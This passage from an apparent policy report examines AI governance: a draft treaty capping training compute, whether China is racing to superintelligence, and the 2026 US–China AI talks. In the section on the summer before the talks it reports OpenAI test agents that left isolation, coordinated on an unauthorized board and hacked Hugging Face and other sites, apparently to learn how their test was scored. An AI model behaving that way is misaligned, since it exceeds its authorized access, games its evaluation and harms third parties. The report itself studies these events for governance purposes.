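or about five years, to reach the cap. Anyone hoping to get there in six months would have to hide about 160 chips, and the draft relies on sales records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice to find them.

The scheme is also most fragile if a government hides chips before inspectors make their first count. With 10,000 hidden chips, it could reach the cap in about three days and complete a run 100 times larger in under ten months. Newly made chips are fairly easy to track because few factories can produce them. Chips already sold are much harder to find, and an inspector who finds no hidden chips can't be sure that none exist.

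Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if everyone complied. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the pace Aschenbrenner gave for 2024, then after three years a training run at the cap would be equivalent to one with 27 times the compute at the start, and could roughly match the training of GPT-4. So the draft also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify. A ban on research is far harder to enforce than one on data centres, since a researcher can have an important idea without using many chips. It would also require governments to watch scientists closely.

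If any country broke the rules, whether or not it had joined the agreement, members could respond with trade restrictions and other pressure. If those failed, members could sabotage the offender's project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. This resembles MAIM with the addition of inspections and the earlier red line that Abecassis wanted. But a treaty permitting force does not make it easier to use against a nuclear power, and the Baruch Plan's "sure punishment" had the same weakness.

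Closing markets, the penalty IDAIS proposes, is safer to carry out than using force, and it might deter a government that values trade more than the chance of an AI lead. A government that expected a decisive advantage would accept the loss of trade, so its compliance would depend on the threat of force or on persuading it that superintelligence would escape its control too.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They thought it would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but warned that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. By their account, delay therefore makes the agreement harder to design and negotiate.

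### Would caution help the reckless?

The summit declarations don't require any country to slow AI development. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, without promising to slow down. People who favor a national lead in AI often object that a cautious state that holds back leaves the future to a reckless one. That objection applies to a country that stops alone or to a treaty that others can break unnoticed, but not to these declarations.

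The MIRI draft addresses the first case by requiring the United States and China to act together. In the second case, the agreement works only if inspectors detect cheating while the other members can still catch up. Negotiators would also have to deal with the months before an agreement took effect, when each side would have a reason to train the largest model it could.

### Disputed risks

A government that doubts the danger might reject any burdensome agreement. Bengio himself has said that there is less scientific consensus about AI than about climate change, according to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance*. In a passage of the *International AI Safety Report* quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the experts find it plausible that progress by 2030 could "slow or plateau", continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". Someone who expects a plateau has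 little reason to accept limits that look urgent to someone who expects acceleration. In the illustrative game between two racing states, the same disagreement determined whether restraint made sense.

Experts also disagree about which dangers deserve a ban. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told *Communications of the ACM* that the call for red lines represents "a very strong consensus". However, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes an expert meeting where participants discussed seven areas, from children's safety to loss of control and autonomous weapons, but did not fully agree on the specific lines.

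In announcing its panel's findings, the UN (2026) said that governments need evidence to act well, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, added that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

That is true, but science couldn't have guaranteed the safety of most earlier technologies either, and the lack of a guarantee is not an estimate of risk. It is a good reason to adopt measures that produce information at a modest cost, such as testing models, reporting accidents and registering large training runs. Governments can drop these measures if the danger turns out to be small. A halt like the one MIRI proposes would delay medicines and other benefits for years, so its supporters need to show that the risk is substantial and that research done during the halt would reduce it.

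### Whose security is "humanity's"?

The IDAIS signatories speak for humanity but come mainly from the United States, China, Britain and Canada. A scientist in one of those countries may worry first about losing control of superintelligence, while a minister in a poorer country may worry more about lacking computing power or about workers losing their jobs to foreign software. When the UN appointed its panel, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance, according to a UN press release.

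Defenders of the shared-risk framing can answer that an engineered pandemic would also reach poor countries, which often have the weakest hospitals and could do little to stop it. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a related point, describing AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). If a few companies can endanger everyone, countries without any such companies have the strongest claim to a say in decisions about AI.

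So far, wider participation has come with less attention to catastrophic risk. The 28 countries at Bletchley acknowledged that risk, while the 90 at New Delhi endorsed a text about access and growth. Opposition from poorer countries may not be the reason, since the United States also opposed addressing the subject. But if Washington and Beijing wrote a treaty on superintelligence by themselves, it would require other countries to forgo a technology they never had. Like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an AI agreement would probably need to offer those countries something in return, such as a share of the computing power in monitored facilities.

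### Emergency powers and private interests

Almost any power can seem justified if humanity's survival is at stake. According to the Inquirer, Lovelace told the General Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," referring to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Her objection was poorly aimed, because the panel she was criticizing cannot even recommend policy, let alone take authority over AI. By September 2026, her government had agreed to discuss AI directly with one of those authoritarian governments.

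The MIRI draft shows that the worry is serious. Somebody would decide which research was too dangerous, and a government could use that power against scientists it disliked. Supporters can point out that a race also concentrates power, and that a treaty at least gives several governments a veto. They could reduce the danger further by limiting inspectors to large chip clusters and making the rules expire unless members renew them. The research ban is the part most open to abuse, but without it the chip limits would gradually stop working.

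Another suspicion is that the companies' warnings serve their own interests. The heads of three leading AI developers signed the extinction statement, and two weeks earlier Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Licences cost a large company relatively little and may keep smaller rivals out. Talk of a distant catastrophe can also distract from harm that a company's products are causing now.

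Hinton and Bengio reached the same view of the danger as AI company leaders but had no company to protect, and Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. A warning can be both self-interested and true, so it helps to see what a company asks for when a rule would burden it. The IDAIS scientists want developers to prove that their systems are safe and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which few companies would do voluntarily. By 2025, OpenAI was citing national security in its lobbying against state rules. A company can present AI as a national-security asset or a shared risk to get the rules it prefers, so governments need people who can check its claims without relying on it for evidence.

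## Evidence on the US–China race: official language, Chinese policy and public opinion

The case for treating advanced AI as a national-security asset depends on a rival trying to reach the most powerful AI first, and in American arguments that rival is nearly always China. Much of the dispute about whether China is racing comes from people using "race" to mean different things. China clearly competes with the United States in AI models, chips and military technology. There is much less evidence that its government is trying to build superintelligence and use it to dominate other countries.

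### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concludes in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). In an article for The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he calls the story "powerful, yet misleading".

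His claim is narrower than the chapter's title suggests. It concerns only a race to superintelligence, so it is compatible with fierce competition over everything else. It is also partly a claim about who says there is a race. Even if only Americans say so, it could still be true, because a government racing in secret wouldn't announce it.

The broader idea of an AI contest did have a Chinese source. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and American fears of losing a race date from that year. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that race talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. But they wrote that the talk reflected "real shifts in strategy", and gave China's announced ambitions as an example.

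Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US–China race dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling, a worry he shares with Futerman and with Rendall and colleagues. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that American companies aim their warnings at Washington, but Beijing hears them too. She adds that if Chinese leaders thought they couldn't catch up, they might disrupt the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan. Werner still thinks AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage. She allows that alarm would be reasonable if China were fully committed and Washington lagged behind, but in 2024 she saw little sign of that.

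Describing AI development as a race may already be having an effect in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said in one meeting that this line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is one person's remark, and Chinese advocates of safety face other obstacles too.

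### Companies as power brokers

In April 2026 Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. One of the four also wrote Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which presents much of the study's evidence.

American technology companies began invoking competition with China early. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook users'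 data, so he had an obvious reason to shift attention away from his company.

Later campaigns were larger. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race story a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them patronage from their own government and perhaps from others.

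Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic says the United States must deny China advanced chips to win, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Speakers have likewise used China to argue against American regulation, both because China has rules and because it might not adopt similar ones. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of American congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme and quotes a speaker who warned Congress against copying China's state-driven rules. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that Biden's order had held American companies back without anyone asking whether China would do the same.

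When people use the race story to support every policy, it doesn't help anyone choose between them, but this doesn't show that the story is false. Werner, who is critical of the companies, thinks the early writings of Altman and Amodei show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats, but they accept that some of the people involved probably believe what they say.

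The brokers' power is also hard to measure. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, warned about China and won large defence contracts in the same years. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies may have persuaded officials, or officials who already feared China may have sought out suppliers. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the research groups that Transformer describes as shaping Biden's chip controls.

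### How hard China competes

In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that China should achieve self-reliance and "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to the state news agency, quoted in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025). Xi did not name the United States.

In May 2024 the Chinese government announced a $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry, its third in a decade. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes Huawei's Ascend 910C chip as comparable to the best American products and credits China with more than 70 percent of the world's AI patent filings. Patents are a weak measure, since a country can file many without leading in anything, and UTS also reports that the United States still dominates the most-cited research. The chips matter more because they could let China keep building advanced models if it lost access to American chips.

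China also wants AI for its armed forces. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a state-led model that builds AI into surveillance, defence and industrial policy. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) found that these efforts had had only mixed success. Still, a neighbor such as Taiwan has reason to worry about Chinese military AI, whether or not anyone in the Chinese government is thinking about superintelligence.

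Some Chinese companies talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of the American ones and well placed to follow them to superintelligence.

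### What Chinese policy says about AGI

Chinese government plans differ from Wu's speech. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national strategy for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention general AI, but only in a line about exploring its "development paths". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this line may be less dramatic than it looks in English.

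China's actions seem to fit its plans. According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that bigger language models will achieve it and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

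American companies are investing far more in AI than Chinese companies are. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone invested in OpenAI. Alibaba is a fairer comparison, because Zhipu is a start-up. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, which is still small beside the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres.

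Low spending can mean that China isn't trying to race or that it can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, their restraint is partly a response to shortage and might end once they have more of both. An American official could then conclude that the chip controls are working. What Chinese companies do when they can buy more chips will be better evidence of China's intentions.

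Judging China by its government and America by its companies is also inconsistent. The White House's 2025 plan doesn't make AGI the goal either, and Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Neither country is clearly racing to AGI if that requires a government plan to get there, but both are if it is enough for large companies to be trying. The real differences are that American companies spend far more and the American government talks openly about dominance.

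| What "racing" could mean | Evidence that China is doing it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Competing for leadership in AI | The 2017 plan, Xi's "competitive edge", the chip fund | Hardly any |
| Adopting AI for military use | Official defence policy, work on unmanned weapons | Mixed results so far |
| Companies trying to build AGI | Statements by the heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu | They spend much less than American companies |
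| A state programme to reach superintelligence first | One cautious line in the Five-Year Plan | No known pooling of computing power |

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is about the last row, and on public evidence he is probably right. This would not much reassure Aschenbrenner, who expected the CCP to "wake up" to AGI later, so his account predicts that China would not be racing in the early years. But the two disagree about what to do in the meantime, because Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks announcing a race could start one.

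### China's language of shared risk

Chinese officials often use the shared-risk framing abroad. In October 2023, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks states to keep AI under human control and to cooperate against its misuse by terrorists and criminals. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization there, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

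One of the Action Plan's 13 points deals with safety, calling for risk assessment, testing and sharing of information about threats. Most of the others are about development: data, infrastructure, common standards, open-source communities and help for poorer countries. Xi also emphasized development at the opening of the 2026 conference, where he asked China and the world to "encourage open-source development and openness, cooperation and sharing" (quoted in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

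A state can share the benefits of AI by giving others access to it, or treat its dangers as shared by accepting limits. Chinese proposals include both but offer much more on access than on limits. The two can also conflict, because anyone, including the criminals and terrorists the 2023 Initiative warned about, can download an open model and remove its safeguards.

Critics say that this language serves Chinese interests, and much of it does. The 2023 Initiative opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, which is a complaint about American chip controls. Open models win foreign customers for China, which has trouble selling the most advanced hardware. UTS adds that Huawei's chips and software appeal to countries that Western suppliers exclude. An organization based in Shanghai would also give China more influence over the rules than one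 based in Geneva.

American officials make a similar claim for their own country. In a post that Transformer quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real danger to AI safety is another country setting the world's standard. Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Both governments want everyone to use their own country's AI and say that this would be good for everyone.

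A country that is behind has good reason to want the leader restrained, but its proposal to do so may still have merit. A better test than self-interest is whether a government accepts a limit that requires it to give something up. China might, for example, keep its companies from releasing the weights of models that could help someone build a biological weapon, and the United States might limit the very large training runs in which it has an advantage.

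### How three governments write about AI

Two studies examine official language more systematically. Guo and Zhang's comparison of the European Union, the United States and China, published in January 2026, has the wider scope. Its texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's 2023 Initiative. Guo and Zhang had software move through each collection with a "window" 15 terms wide and record which terms fell inside it together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalized pointwise mutual information:

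NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))] / −log *P*(*x*, *y*)

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the term *x*, and *P*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always appear together. The researchers built a network for each government from the pairs that scored above zero, but kept some very common terms that the measure would have dropped.

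In the European network, "safety" is closest to "health" (0.52), and the most influential terms are steps in a certification process. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify. In the American network, "risk" has the most links, connecting to 19 of the 49 other terms, and the influential terms are areas of use such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese network, *anquan* (safety or security) is closest to "stability" (0.24), and the influential terms concern generated content and its labelling.

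Guo and Zhang call this condition "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things. They argue that it undermines the view that powers are competing over a single asset. That conclusion goes too far, because the United States and China could regulate chatbots in completely different ways and still want the same chips for the same military purposes. Governance documents would also contain little about a weapons programme even if one existed.

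Some of the findings also depend on terms that rarely appear. A term that appears once is counted in 15 successive windows. The published tables show "robustness" and "reliability" in exactly 15 windows each in the American texts, so each apparently occurs only once. The conclusion that Americans understand safety as an engineering property depends heavily on those two terms. The evidence for the Chinese result is stronger, because "stability" appears in 135 windows, equivalent to about nine occurrences, and 128 of those windows also contain *anquan*, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The evidence for the European link between safety and health is stronger still, because "health" appears 83 times.

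Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may act differently. The period they study also ends in 2025, and on his first day in office that year, Trump revoked the American executive order they cite.

### Twenty-five American texts

The study by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, published by the Universidad de los Andes, covers only the United States, so it can show how American institutions describe the problem but not whether China is racing. The 25 texts came from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and *The New York Times*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", counted the codes, and recorded which ones appeared together. They started with codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading.

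The most telling result is which ideas accompany each other. The table gives the number of times two codes coincided.

| | With "risk" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 0 | 18 |

Passages about catastrophe often discussed regulation and never militarization, while passages about adversaries showed nearly the opposite pattern. This matches the difference between the shared-risk and asset framings, although most of the writers weren't thinking about either label.

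Most of the scientific and technical texts described AI as a danger to humanity. The exceptions included *Situational Awareness* and the conservative policy programme Project 2025, which both treated China as the threat. A State Department statement described no threat, so official language about AI isn't always about security.

The researchers selected government documents that discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the sample can't show how often American officials talk about AI in those terms. Long reports also contribute more passages than one-sentence statements, so a few documents may account for much of the table. A document's subject affects the count too. For example, "militarization" makes up 43.7 percent of the codes in a Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security.

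### A survey experiment from 2018

Neither study shows whether this language persuades people. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested that in an experiment for their 2019 report, *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the report in June 2018.

Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

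- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms-race article warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave a similar warning, and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that worsened the arms race. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

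People weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Of the messages tested, only the arms-race article had much effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The nationalist article didn't noticeably increase support for investment, perhaps because people had heard its argument before.

The experiment can't establish that warning people about war works better than appealing to humanity, and its result needed to be replicated before anyone based a campaign on it. The two articles also quoted different men, and some respondents may have trusted Musk more than Hawking. In addition, there were six comparisons, because three messages were each tested on two statements. If no message had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 percent threshold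 would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26 percent.

The control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect each article had beyond that of the race story, not the effect of the story itself, which is what worries Ó hÉigeartaigh. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2018 ChatGPT didn't exist, few Americans had a settled view of AI, and the race in question was about weapons and surveillance rather than superintelligence.

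A more recent poll, which Gallup conducted in spring 2025, supports the finding that Americans don't see a simple choice between leading and being careful. Gallup ran it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to keep the United States ahead in technology. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and 9 percent preferred speed. The poll didn't test competing messages, so it can't replace the 2018 experiment, but it suggests that most voters don't share the view of politicians who present safety rules as a gift to China.

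### Reading intentions

A published plan shows what a government wants others to read. China could have left superintelligence out of the AI+ Initiative because it has no interest in it, because officials disagree, or because it would rather not alarm Washington. The document would be the same in all three cases, so a more careful count of its words wouldn't show which explanation is right. Surveys are even weaker evidence of China's intentions, because American voters have no special knowledge of what the Politburo intends, and their opinions only loosely limit what their own government does.

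Actions that are hard to fake are better evidence than official statements. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. Rendall and colleagues point out that China shows no comparable secrecy about AI. Its companies still release strong models for free, which would be unlikely if China saw AI as a weapon for gaining lasting dominance. One objection is that openness suits a country that is behind and may end once it catches up. Possible signs of such a change include leading Chinese developers no longer releasing their models, their best researchers no longer publishing, or the state starting to gather chips into a few guarded sites.

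Even good evidence of what China is doing today would not establish what it will do next year, because a government can change its mind faster than its rival can build a data centre. American officials therefore have to estimate a probability, and fairly small differences in that estimate can matter. In Katzke and Futerman's example, cutting the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent was enough to reverse the American decision. Reading Chinese policy documents might lower an official's estimate from 80 percent to 20 percent, but lowering it to 5 percent would probably require inspectors.

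## The US–China talks of 2026

Talks between governments can be better evidence of intentions than policy documents, because a negotiator can ask the other side to give something up. In their 2026 talks, the United States and China agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither publicly agreed to give up anything in AI. Meanwhile, the United States tightened its limits on the chips Chinese companies can use.

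### The summer before the talks

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

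The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have gone a week without knowing whether it was an accident, a crime or an American attack. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, OpenAI's agents also hacked other websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories reported similar incidents.

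On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. A company can't carry out the other two alone, and the third needs governments, including the American one, to agree. Later that month Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

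### From Beijing to Washington

Before Trump visited Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). At the summit, the two governments still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US government was therefore treating China as both a thief of an American asset and a partner in managing AI's risks.

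Each side could also present the talks as a sign of its own strength. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. American officials who think China is far behind could say that Beijing needed the talks more.

The first session took place in September. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) described it beforehand as the first official bilateral meeting devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. (Biden's officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.) Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

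Having the Treasury lead the talks put AI on the same agenda as tariffs and farm exports. This gives both sides something to trade, but a dispute over chips or soybeans could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington on 23 September. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports in its headline that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House meeting, while Trump resisted curbs. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) noted that Trump's government was discussing with China the kind of guardrails that he rejected in public.

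### Two accounts of one agreement

The two governments published separate accounts of what their leaders agreed to. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
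| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The US and Chinese accounts differ only on what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry politely avoided agreeing. It said only that it "respects the US side's wording" and that everyone could discuss the matter further, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

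The name could cause confusion, because a channel limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would have no incidents to cover today. The Trump administration uses the term to mean AI in general, so its channel should cover the same incidents as China's, but the officials who write the detailed rules will have to specify this.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added that the presidents had agreed to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The Hugging Face attack differed from misuse because nobody had told the agents to carry it out.

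Kratsios supported dialogue but said how far the American government would go. In a post that Stan quotes, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position is consistent, because a government can want warning of accidents abroad and still refuse to let anyone else limit what its own companies build.

### What a warning would need

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". He adds that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

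A Cold War agreement offers a more useful model than a telephone line. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Officials on both sides therefore knew what they had to report. A similar rule for AI might cover any agent that escapes its developer's control and enters a computer network in the other country.

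Even a clear rule would depend on what governments know. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, and until then the White House could not have told Beijing anything useful. A channel between the two governments can therefore work only if companies detect escaped agents quickly and report them to their own government first.

The government receiving a warning also has to believe it. A state that ordered a cyberattack could claim it was an accident, and the best proof of a real accident would be the developer's records of what its AI agents did. Those records might also reveal what the model can do and how the developer tried to contain it, which a government that regards AI as an asset would want to keep secret.

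Governments still have good reason to use such a channel. The country whose agents have escaped gains the most from explaining quickly, because it might otherwise face retaliation for something it never ordered. Even racers in a prisoner's dilemma want to avoid a war by mistake, so the channel requires much less trust than a limit on AI development would. But it does not slow a race or make an escape less likely.

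### Bessent's speech

Bessent made the fullest American case for the talks on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and said their interests would not always coincide.

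Sharing test methods would go further than sharing warnings, because it could prevent some accidents. It would also partly meet the request by scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety to keep safety research apart from competition between states. A method for checking whether a model hides its abilities during a test would help American and Chinese laboratories equally.

Other tests are harder to share. To test whether a model can break into a power grid, an evaluator has to build a realistic exercise that a rival's hackers could learn from. Even a list of the abilities that American evaluators test most carefully would reveal what worries them. The two sides could start by sharing methods for detecting deception and loss of control, and keep the most dangerous cyber and biological tests to themselves. The September accounts mention neither testing nor methods, so this part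 of the plan was still only an American expectation.

### New chip rules, then Shenzhen

Six days after the speech, the Commerce Department announced new rules against China's use of advanced AI chips. American export controls already stopped Chinese companies from buying the best ones, but the companies could still rent computing power from foreign data centres that had them. The new rules are meant to prevent this. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

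The timing may have had as much to do with American politics as with AI. Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November over a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American security services suspected of spying. China's foreign ministry called the suspicion groundless. Trump worked behind the scenes for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reappointed him on 23 November. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, an economist said officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration. If so, they had some reason to keep dealing with Trump himself.

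Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Before the meeting, Trump told APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. He then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah reports. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump accepted the part of the shared-risk view that says AI has dangers to manage, but rejected its usual conclusion that countries need common rules.

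In the meeting, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). "Safety" probably translates the Chinese *anquan*, which also means "security," so Xi could have meant accidents, cyberattacks or threats to political stability. The two countries would have to choose among these for an agreement to work. The Chinese account didn't mention chips.

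That account doesn't mention chips, though China had threatened two days earlier to retaliate over U.S. export controls on them. Xi could have refused to discuss AI risks until Washington withdrew the controls. He seems to have kept the subjects apart, at least in public, which suggests that one round of export controls isn't enough to end the talks. But Xi gave up nothing by continuing the talks, so his willingness to do so is weak evidence of how China would react if the United States asked for a real limit.

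### A human being involved

After his return, Bessent said in a CNBC interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the rule, one that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

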